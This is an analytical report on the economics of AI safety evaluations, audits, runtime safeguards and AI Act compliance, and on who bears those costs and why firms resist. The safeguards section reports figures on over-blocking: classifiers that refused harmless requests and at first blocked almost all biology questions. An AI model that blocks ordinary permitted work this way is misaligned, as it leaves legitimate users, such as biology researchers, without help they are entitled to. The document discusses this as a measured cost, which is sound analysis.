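Checking a finished benchmark for errors is cheap by comparison. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI auditor that does this for about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for 500 tasks. That price excludes the human work of repairing faulty tasks.

Human experts cost much more than computing in some tests. RE-Bench, built by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares AI agents with people on research engineering tasks of up to eight hours. The computing for one pass costs $140 to $840. The human comparison group made 71 attempts. At $3,000 per expert-day, a rate used in a 2023 estimate discussed below, 71 full days would cost $213,000. These results can be reused for many models, but only until models become too capable for the tasks.

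Tests of biological and chemical risk need experts for each new model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial with two scenarios, each with 16 participants who had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. That is up to 512 hours of work, or $192,000 at the same daily rate, not including pay for the graders.

The graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days. Asking for an estimate costs far less than measuring the difference, because a second group of the same size, working for 15 days each without the model, would cost about seven times as much as the first. The cost of a requirement to measure "uplift" can therefore vary widely, depending on whether a regulator accepts expert judgement in place of a comparison group.

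### What an outside audit costs

The most useful estimates of audit fees come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They propose that outside auditors examine a whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making, because testing a public model well provides little information about a riskier one that only staff can use. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor sees and how far the auditor must trust the company.

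| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
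| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal processes, with constant monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", and they don't list the tasks or hours behind them, so readers can't check them. The prices for levels 3 and 4, the two highest, are especially speculative because level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work better than most, but their employers would gain from demand for audits.

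The yearly cost depends on how often a company needs an audit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Level 1 audits of all three would have cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in total. Anthropic spends that much on research computing in less than an hour and a half. Its staff would also need time to answer questions and prepare documents, which the estimates do not show separately.

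Developers' current payments to outside evaluators are a poor guide to these fees, because most of those evaluators do less. Brundage and colleagues found that they usually get the same access as ordinary customers, test a model once, and depend on the developer's goodwill and sometimes its money. The best current work reaches level 1, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Help Net Security doesn't report what they charged or how long the tests took.

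Ordinary access can also spoil a test that an outsider has paid for. Fable 5's safeguards route some requests to a weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but only 17.6% of those where the safeguards stepped in. To measure what the underlying model can do, an auditor needs a version without the safeguards, which the developer must supply and secure.

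### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

A much lower estimate dates from the negotiations over the AI Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the European Parliament's proposal for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under discussion. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, wanted to show that strict rules were affordable. Its figures for a model trained with 10^24 operations were:

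| Item | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | Five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | Ten expert-days at $3,000, company staff to help for a month, a €30,000 flat fee, and a 10% chance of having to repeat it all |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | The same for every model |

The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of a €61 million investment. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society assumed longer evaluations and a 90% chance of a second external one. This raised the cost to €1.4 million, but the investment rose to €2 billion, so the share fell to 0.07%.

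The inputs reproduce the totals, unlike those of some other estimates of the Act's cost. The documentation figure, €330,000 for a quality management system plus €30,000 for technical documentation, is probably too high. The €330,000 matches the top of the CEPS range, which already includes the documentation of one product.

The testing figures are too low for a frontier developer today. The external evaluation costs well under half as much as the cheapest level 1 audit. Five people working for three months put in about 2,600 hours, and Anthropic's expert trial for Mythos 5.2 alone could have used a fifth of that. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. The Future Society also did not include a separate line for evaluation computing, which was a smaller omission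 in 2023 than it would be now.

Another problem with the percentages is that The Future Society charged each model with the full purchase price of the hardware that trained it. For GPT-4, hardware makes up €413 million of the €457 million investment, although OpenAI could use the same chips again. The Future Society calculated GPT-4's compliance cost of about €1 million as 0.22% of the investment, but it would be 1–2% of the $50 million to $100 million that the EvalEval Coalition gives for training.

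Its main conclusion still holds for the largest developers. Even if evaluating a 10^26-operation model cost ten times the 2023 estimate, the total would be €14 million, less than 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in six months. The 1.34% figure is for a requirement that never became law. The final Act requires these evaluations only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, for which The Future Society estimated 0.42%.

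### The running cost of safeguards

If tests find a dangerous capability, the developer has to prevent its misuse, which adds to the cost of every request. Anthropic has published figures for successive versions of its "constitutional classifiers", smaller AI systems that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

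In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the system stronger and cheaper in three steps. They first replaced separate checks of questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which caught more attacks but cost 50% more. Then they added a small classifier that screens all traffic first and passes only about 10% to the expensive one. Finally, they used a probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces as it writes.

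| Version | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | About 36% | – |
| Small classifier in front | About 7% | – |
| With probes | About 1% | 0.05% |

The two middle figures for computing are calculations from the ratios in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper's 50% increase in compute for the second step is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the compute used to run the model. Multiplying the ratios for all the steps gives a final overhead of just under 1%, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure.

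The improvement in refusals is less certain. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic.

Classifiers can be expensive to run even if they add only a small percentage to a large computing bill. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. An overhead of 23.7% on that sum would be $564 million, and 1% would be $24 million, which is still more than the estimated yearly cost of the most thorough audit. These figures only illustrate scale, because the $2.38 billion may already include the cost of some classifiers. Anthropic also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so the classifiers may use capacity that could have served paying customers.

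The 0.05% would badly understate refusals caused by the safeguards on Anthropic's 2026 models, which also cover cybersecurity and much more of biology. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Sessions and single requests are different units, but most of the gap is probably due to Anthropic's decision to have the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, to lower the chance of missing a dangerous one. At first, it blocked almost all questions on biology.

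Later versions blocked less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These are Anthropic's own measurements. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so the remaining burden falls heavily on customers who do biology research.

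Nobody has estimated what these blocks cost. A blocked customer still gets an answer from a weaker model, so the loss is smaller than with an outright refusal. There is some evidence that the blocks affect sales. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One founder's remark can't support an estimate, but a developer could make one by comparing how often customers leave after frequent blocks with how often other customers leave.

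### The cost of delay

No frontier developer has published a measurement of what a delayed release cost it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users from 12 June to 1 July 2026 after the US government placed export controls on it, but the company's account gives no figure for lost revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company's listing documents disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, but the article doesn't give the cost of that delay.

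The calculation itself is simple:

*Delay cost = days of delay × extra daily revenue from the new model × profit margin + lasting loss of customers to rivals*

The extra revenue a new model would bring in is the hard part to estimate, because existing customers keep paying for the old model while they wait. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $126 million a day, and Tom's Hardware calculates that it keeps 66% after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If a new model raised revenue by 5%, a week's delay would cost about $29 million. The cost would be $6 million with a 1% rise and $116 million with a 20% rise. All three percentages are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the choice of percentage. Objections that cite the company's total daily revenue as the cost of delay certainly overstate it.

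Developers can also avoid delay by accepting other burdens. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have held back Fable 5 by "weeks or months". It chose to release the model with crude safeguards and accept the complaints. An estimate that attributes both the full delay and all the wrongly blocked requests to a rule counts two burdens when the company had to accept only one.

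An audit delays a release only if the release has to wait for it. Fable 5.1 came out about twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that. A level 1 audit of a few weeks could fit into such a gap if the auditor gets an early version. A level 2 audit takes months, so requiring a new one before every release would slow the company down considerably. Auditing the company yearly, with a shorter check of each model, would avoid most of that delay.

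## Finding who pays

The firm that pays for an audit does not always bear the cost. It may charge its customers more, push work back to its suppliers, give its staff extra tasks without extra time, or leave its owners with a smaller profit. Who bears the cost depends mainly on the firm's size, its contracts, and whether its rivals face the same cost.

### The arithmetic of firm size

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The CEPS study's upper figure for first-year costs at a company of 100 employees is about €401,400. That is 20% of revenue for a company that brings in €2 million, and 0.2% for one that brings in €200 million.

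Those two percentages exaggerate the gap. A company with €2 million in revenue probably has far fewer than 100 employees. The three-person start-up would spend €155,000 to €207,000 in its first year, or 8–10% of €2 million. The larger company probably sells more than one high-risk product. If it sold 20, documenting each extra product and meeting the five requirements for it would bring the company's total to €1.1–1.5 million, or 0.6–0.8% of revenue. The small firm's share would still be at least ten times as large.

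*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) examines how compliance costs affect profit. Wu and Liu are the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, but their model uses hypothetical figures rather than the company's accounts. They tripled the fixed compliance cost of two imaginary companies.

| | Start-up | "Tech giant" |
|---|---|---|
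| Revenue | $2 million | $20 million |
| Gross profit (40% of revenue) | $800,000 | $8 million |
| Other expenses (12%) | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| Variable compliance cost (5%) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Fixed compliance cost, before and after | $200,000, then $600,000 | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| Operating margin, before and after | 13%, then −7% | 22%, then 20% |

The model comes down to one line:

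*Operating margin = 23% − (fixed compliance cost ÷ revenue)*

A company therefore makes a loss once its fixed compliance cost exceeds 23% of its revenue. With a compliance cost of $600,000, the start-up would break even at $2.6 million in revenue, so growing by 30% would eliminate its loss.

Several of Wu and Liu's assumptions are doubtful. They give no reason for tripling the cost. Their "tech giant" would be a medium-sized company by the EU's turnover limits, and a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.002 percentage points of margin. They also assume that both companies have the same fixed cost, however many products they sell, and that neither raises its prices. If they lost no sales, the start-up would have to charge about 21% more to recover the extra $400,000, and the larger company about 2% more. The model correctly shows that a fixed cost hurts small firms more, but not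 how large the cost is.

PerceptIn's own costs, which Wu and Liu report separately, are more informative. For a pilot project in a European city, the company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for dealing with the authorities. It spent 400 days and $200,000, because each answer from its engineers led to more questions. In China it paid $25,000 a month to run a test site because no testing rules existed. In Japan it spent $500,000 over two years, partly on marketing to win officials' confidence. Compliance cost $344,000 per project on average, 2.3 times as much as research and development.

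These are one company's figures, and not everyone would count the marketing as a compliance cost. Wu and Liu blame the overruns on the lack of a standard process, so their experience is better evidence that unclear requirements are expensive than that standards are expensive.

### Duties and contracts along the supply chain

An AI product often passes through several firms. One trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls any firm that modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". A provider then builds the finished system and sells it to a deployer, such as an employer, which may have customers of its own.

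The AI Act shifts part of the provider's work to firms further up the supply chain. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider and each supplier of a model, tool or service used in the system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. If someone else turns a firm's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the firm must also disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes.

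Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains why this can be expensive. Suppose a tool for analysing job applications uses an AI agent that calls on several models and a web search service. The tool's provider may not know who all its suppliers are, and the search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system. Collecting information from every supplier would be a heavy burden for the provider. Schnurr recommends that each firm deal only with its direct suppliers, who would in turn ask theirs.

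Suppliers have costs too, especially those that receive similar requests from many customers. They can publish general information once, but some may prefer to ban high-risk uses. The developer of an ordinary AI system already has this option, and Schnurr wants other suppliers to have a similar one. This would protect firms that never meant to serve the high-risk market, but a provider that lost a supplier would have to find another or do without. Large suppliers would benefit from narrow duties, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series that published Schnurr's paper.

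Even a cooperative supplier cannot disclose every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several components interact. The firm at the end of the supply chain then has to pay for tests to find the risk.

Contracts mostly settle who pays when something goes wrong. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online software.

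| Share of contracts | AI vendors | Online software |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the size of the AI sample. Liability caps matter most to small firms. If a supplier's error costs a start-up €500,000 and the contract caps the supplier's liability at €50,000, the start-up bears the other €450,000. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that customers can buy more expensive enterprise plans with higher caps, so a firm can pay to move some of this risk back to the supplier. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI promises to cover certain copyright and similar claims against business customers, but not if the customer switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

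A rule that binds only the firm adapting a model may save the model's developer money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game in which a developer first makes a model safer and another firm then improves it further. Suppose the two firms split revenue equally, revenue is four times the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

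| | No rule | Finished product must reach 1.8 | Model must reach 1.1 and product 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Safety added by the adapting firm | 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Final safety | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Developer's profit | 3 | 3.6 | 3.19 |
| Adapting firm's profit | 3 | 0.36 | 3.19 |

If a rule covers only the finished product, the developer can contribute nothing to safety, because the adapting firm must reach a safety level of 1.8 anyway. The adapting firm's safety spending rises from 1 to 3.24, yet the product is less safe than before. Suitable rules for both firms raise safety and both firms' profits. The example is only illustrative, and it assumes a fixed revenue split, which firms might renegotiate.

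Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model with several competing downstream firms. A likely reason is that Tsoy's developer invests in safety before it negotiates its fee, so a less safe AI model earns it less, whereas the firms in Laufer and colleagues' game first agree how to split the revenue. Neither paper tests its model on real contracts. A regulator worried about such cost-shifting could check whether developers cut their own testing after the high-risk duties begin to apply.

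### When a firm can raise its prices

A firm can recover a cost more easily if the cost rises with use. Tsoy compares charging for a model per token (a small piece of text) with charging a flat subscription. The per-token fee makes each extra unit of a downstream firm's product more expensive to produce, so the firm sells less at a higher price. The subscription doesn't change how much the firm produces.

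Compliance costs work the same way. Developers usually charge by the amount of text processed (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*), so they can add the cost of screening each request to the price. A quality management system, by contrast, costs the same however much the firm sells. If the firm already charges the most profitable price, raising it would reduce profit, so the owners bear the fixed cost at first. Customers pay later if the cost drives some firms out of the market or keeps new ones from entering, because the remaining firms can then charge more.

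How much of a cost a firm can pass on also depends on whether its competitors face the same cost. Tsoy's equations allow a rough calculation for ten firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). If a rule adds €1 per unit to every firm's costs, prices rise by about 85 cents. If it adds €1 to only one firm's costs, that firm raises its price by about 38 cents and loses sales to the others. The exact amounts depend on the model's simple demand curve, but a company that says it "can't pass on the cost" has a stronger case if a standard binds it alone than if a law binds the whole industry.

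The last buyer in the supply chain may have no direct way to pass on a higher cost. An employer, for example, cannot bill job applicants for more expensive CV-screening software. It has to absorb the cost, raise its own prices, or go back to reading CVs by hand.

### When a costly rule helps a large firm

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out a theory of "raising rivals' costs". A dominant firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs, as long as the change raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more.

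In Tsoy's model, too, a firm's profit falls as its own costs rise and increases as its competitors' costs rise. For example, two firms might sell moderately similar products that each cost €50 to make, in a market where no customer would pay more than €100. If a rule adds €2 per unit to the large firm's cost and €10 to the small firm's, the large firm's profit rises by about 3% and the small firm's falls by 44%. In this example, the large firm gains whenever its rival's cost rises by more than four times as much as its own. If the products were almost identical, twice as much would be enough.

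Those are costs per unit. A fixed cost helps a large firm only if it makes rivals close, shrink or stay out of the market. In Wu and Liu's example, the "tech giant" loses $400,000 of profit a year. If the start-up closed, the tech giant would have to win about 87% of the start-up's former sales to make up for that loss. It would gain more easily if the rule made several start-ups close.

A large company's support for a rule is weak evidence of this motive. The company may want legal certainty, expect something stricter otherwise, or think the rule is a good idea. Better evidence would include:

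- internal documents or lobbying records in which a large firm asks for duties that it already meets and its rivals don't, or opposes exemptions for small firms;
- more closures and fewer new entrants among the firms a rule covers than among similar firms just below its size threshold;
- prices that rise by more than the large firm's own cost per unit;
- higher profits for the large firm after the rule takes effect, compared with similar markets that have no such rule.

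Nobody can run these tests on the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply. They do have the features the theory requires, since much of the cost is fixed and small firms get only limited relief. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit the theory poorly because they raise large developers' costs more than small ones'. CCIA, the technology companies' association, has also argued for overriding state AI laws, although its members may prefer one national rule to many state ones.

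Meta rejected the EU's Code of Practice and the much smaller Mistral AI supported it, so support for the code does not divide neatly by company size either.

### Who does the work inside the firm

Company accounts seldom show who within a firm pays for compliance. Wu and Liu note that accounting rules do not require a company to report compliance costs separately when they are small relative to its finances. The time engineers spend answering regulators' questions usually appears as research and development, and the product team loses hours it would otherwise have spent on the product.

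*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, documentation, safety and similar tasks. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Managers assign engineers to building the model first, which leaves few people for testing. Product teams often set the budget and timetable, so the people who check for bias may have time for only a superficial look. Staff make up for the shortage by taking on work outside their formal roles, which many of the studies link to burnout.

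Safety work is harder for start-ups than for large companies, which often have dedicated teams. But conditions have improved in some places. Before 2023, individual volunteers within companies did much of this work, whereas later studies describe more specialist jobs and routine procedures.

The review is better evidence of who does the work than of how much it costs. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and most participants came from the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe. People who work in responsible AI may also notice that it is understaffed sooner than their managers do. A company that wants to measure the burden should have its engineers record their hours for a few months.

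Safety work seldom helps an engineer's career, but Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which good documentation had become part of some employees' performance targets. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), professionals said bonuses often depended on company objectives such as getting a system certified. Such a bonus rewards staff for passing the audit, whether or not the system gets safer. The same interviewees expected companies to do the legal minimum and said many companies saw fines as an acceptable risk.

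Splitting AI work between teams can also leave no one taking responsibility for preventing harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners, who mostly agreed that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job. An engineer who built translation demos from open-source parts didn't take full responsibility for the parts and expected the final client to deal with any bias. A technical lead further down the chain was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers. Another engineer said he had no time in his normal week for responsible AI, because nobody above him had asked him to work on it.

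The paperwork often went to people with little status. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a short document on what a model does and where it fails. A woman on another team felt stuck with the "release steps" that nobody else wanted. A researcher who talked to customers thought he might be better placed than an engineer to complete his company's ethics assessment, but it wasn't his role.

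Handing the work to a contractor still takes engineers' time, which the contractor's low hourly rate doesn't include. The contractor has to get the information from the engineers, and if they don't have time to explain, the document will be poor. An auditor who later finds the gaps will create more work for the same engineers.

The AI Act could cause similar confusion. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) looks at teams that release software every two or three weeks. The Act requires human oversight but does not specify whether the whole team, a separate specialist or the product owner (who decides what the team works on next) should provide it. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when several teams and levels of management share responsibility, it may be impossible to identify anyone who must answer for a harmful result. For each task, a manager can ask which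 one person is responsible, how many hours that person has for it, and what other work will stop.

### Unpaid open-source developers

Open-source software makes it harder to work out who pays, because some of its developers are volunteers with no customers to charge and no employer to give them time for paperwork.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, tries to spare volunteers the cost of compliance. It does not cover open-source software supplied outside a business, or people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. Foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face administrative fines. A manufacturer that uses an open-source component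 must check it and meet the full duties for the finished product.

Article 25 of the AI Act similarly exempts people who publish free and open-source tools from signing agreements with providers, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the CV-screening start-up uses a volunteer's free library to test for bias, the volunteer doesn't have to give it any documents, and the start-up must check for itself that the library works.

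Under these exemptions, companies can still send volunteers questions and requests for fixes. Volunteers can ignore them, but those who answer are doing unpaid compliance work for a business. Cost estimates that count only the hours firms pay for will omit that work. A company that depends on a free component could pay the component's maintainer for the documentation, which may well cost less than having its own engineers study unfamiliar code.

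### When governments or nonprofits do the testing

Taxpayers fund the UK government's AI Security Institute, while METR relies mainly on donations. When either group tests a model, the developer avoids most of an auditor's fee but still has to provide secure access and staff to answer questions. Governments can recover some of their costs from developers, as New York does under the RAISE Act.

Public support can also lower a small firm's costs. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform summarises a study of the original AI Act proposal that estimated compliance costs of €301,200 for a small or medium-sized firm, or €229,444 if it used European innovation hubs and testing facilities. Some of the €72,000 difference is a real saving, because many firms share the same experts and equipment. Whoever funds the hubs and facilities pays the rest. The estimate is very uncertain, and another method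 in the same study put the firm's cost at about €4 million.

Free testing is a small subsidy to a large developer, which can easily afford a level 1 audit. A public or charitable tester has a much tighter budget and must choose which models to examine. If nobody else tests the remaining models, their users and anyone else they affect bear the risk.

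## Finding out why practitioners resist

A company that calls a safety test too expensive may have other reasons for opposing it, and a cheaper test will not remove those. A complaint about cost can contain any of the following:

- The test costs more than the company can afford or thinks worth paying.
- The company pays for the test, but most of the benefit goes to other people.
- A rival that skips the test will release its product sooner or sell it for less.
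- The company can't tell what the rule requires, so it doesn't know when it has done enough.
- Its engineers doubt that the test measures safety.
- The results could reach a court, a journalist or a competitor.
- Its leaders object to the regulation of AI, whatever it costs.

People in the same company can resist a test for different reasons. An engineer may think the test is worthless while the company's lawyer worries about the results, and both may tell a regulator that it costs too much.

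### An invented example

Suppose a test costs a developer 10 and prevents an expected harm of 50 (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). The developer would bear only 5 of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Testing would leave it 5 worse off, so it declines, although society as a whole would gain 40.

A rival that does not test would take business worth 8 from the developer during testing, so testing would leave the developer 13 worse off. Society would still gain 40, because the rival receives the 8 that the developer loses. The table shows the developer's result if the two companies are identical.

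| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | −5 | −13 |
| Developer does not test | +8 | 0 |

If a rule makes both companies test, neither loses business to the other. But each still pays 10 to avoid 5 of harm to itself, so each ends up 5 worse off than without the rule and has a reason to oppose it, even though the two tests together would benefit society by 80. A developer in this position that says it would happily test "if everyone else had to" is either mistaken or insincere.

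The answer changes if the developer bears more of the harm. With a share of 12 instead of 5, each company would be 2 better off if both tested, but a company that tested alone would be 6 worse off. Neither will go first, and both should welcome a rule. The general conditions are:

*A developer tests without a rule if: its share of the harm > cost of the test + business lost to rivals*

*It supports a rule for everyone if: its share of the harm > cost of the test*

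With these numbers, a developer whose share is between 10 and 18 will not test alone but should support a common rule. One whose share is below 10 will also object to the rule. Lawmakers would then have to make the test cheaper, pay part of the cost, increase the developer's liability, or overrule the objection.

In practice, companies could recover some of the loss of 5 by raising their prices. But a common rule protects a company only from rivals that obey it, so the loss of 8 remains if a rival is outside the law's jurisdiction or if nobody enforces the law.

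### What companies say about the AI Act

The most detailed interviews on compliance with the AI Act are in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose start-ups, large companies such as SAP and BMW, and civil society groups to get a range of views. Two researchers then drew themes from the transcripts and sorted the statements by theme.

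Most of the companies supported the Act's aims, and SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The companies objected mainly to duties that were unclear or repeated existing ones. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with the risk-management rules German banks already follow. The head of compliance at Tiplu, which makes medical software, said the only really new element was human oversight. Companies like these would have little to object to if regulators accepted one set of documents for both the Act and the existing rules.

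Tiplu also did not know who would audit it or how. An industrial engineering company was still waiting for examples of when a system becomes high-risk. Customers were passing the uncertainty on to their suppliers. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet, now and in the future, all legal requirements "that may apply", and no supplier can calculate the cost of doing that.

Several interviewees worried about rivals. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, said that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because no authority was enforcing it and others ignored it. Carsten Kraus thought the Act would be good if it bound every country, but a disaster for Europe's economy if it applied only there. Both were describing the loss of 8 in the example, which a rule does not remove if it is unenforced or applies only in one region.

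BMW questioned whether a brake assistant that had already passed vehicle approval would become any safer under a second set of rules.

Few interviewees objected to regulation as such, though some came close. Zerhusen compared the Act to regulating computers because someone could use one to write a ransom note. Yet she also welcomed "moderate regulation" and said her own company would be ready for the Act, but called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. That claim is worth checking with smaller companies themselves. She also said the Act was about a thousand pages long. It is 144 pages in the Official Journal, although the guidance and standards add many more.

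The civil society groups were more sceptical of the complaints. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said companies had helped cause the delays they then cited as a reason to reopen the law.

Hacker and colleagues do not report how many participants gave each reason, so the study can't show which is most common. The German AI Association, a trade body, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have brought in more companies with complaints. Many participants spoke under their company's name, and a manager who does so is unlikely to admit that the company fears what a test would find, so the interviews probably understate this reason. The complaints about deadlines are out of date because the amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties.

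The German AI Association's (2026) statement on the Digital Omnibus suggests that the trade body prefers workable rules to no rules. The association asked for later, fixed dates and less duplicate paperwork, but opposed deleting the duty to train staff in AI. In the same document, however, the association also praised a proposal to make that duty voluntary, which weakens this evidence.

### What larger surveys add

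According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the main obstacles to responsible AI in organisations were gaps in knowledge (59%), limited budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). An earlier edition also asked about unwillingness. Its figures, which appear in Mumanyi (2025), *Main obstacles to the implementation of responsible AI measures, 2024*, were 45% for limited resources, 22% for resistance within the organisation and 16% for lack of support from executives. Unwillingness may be more common than reported, since it is easier to tell a survey that the budget is too small than that managers are unwilling.

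Some obstacles inside a company come from how it is organised, rather than from a lack of money or will. *From Obligation to Specification* surveyed 15 practitioners on the AI Act, and five of them named organisational barriers, such as data that other departments hold and won't easily share.

Trade associations have reported much greater harm from regulation. The App Association, which represents small technology companies, commissioned two surveys of more than 1,000 firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. Its *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* reports that 58% of developers in the EU and UK had delayed a launch because of regulation, and that delays cost small technology firms there an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of the European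 developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not.

The survey shows that many small firms blame regulation for delays. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of the AI Act, because most of the Act's requirements did not yet apply and the firms themselves judged what caused the delays and what they cost. The association also used the results to urge American lawmakers not to copy Europe.

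### What staff inside companies say

Two earlier studies interviewed people whose job is to make AI products fairer and safer. Both took place before the current AI laws applied, so they describe resistance to voluntary work. The studies are still useful because these staff could see how their colleagues reacted when nobody was speaking to a regulator.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. The researchers found participants through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. Participants most often said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, for example from the press or regulators.

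Most interviewees also had trouble showing what their work achieved. Their employers measured revenue, clicks and new users, and none of these figures rises when a company prevents harm. In the invented example, managers see the cost of 10 but not even the benefit of 5 to their own company. Some interviewees tried to show managers that benefit by arguing that a problem is much cheaper to fix before launch than after.

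For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or privacy concerns. The interviewees said that most colleagues liked their ideas but were under pressure to launch on time. Managers judged employees by product metrics, so a delay could hurt an engineer's chance of promotion. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

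Some of the burden came from asking for a review too late. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when any major change threatened the launch date. Reviews at the design stage went better. Engineers also objected to unclear targets. When they received a tool for measuring fairness, they asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Some teams feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but an interviewee who often heard this fear had not seen it come true.

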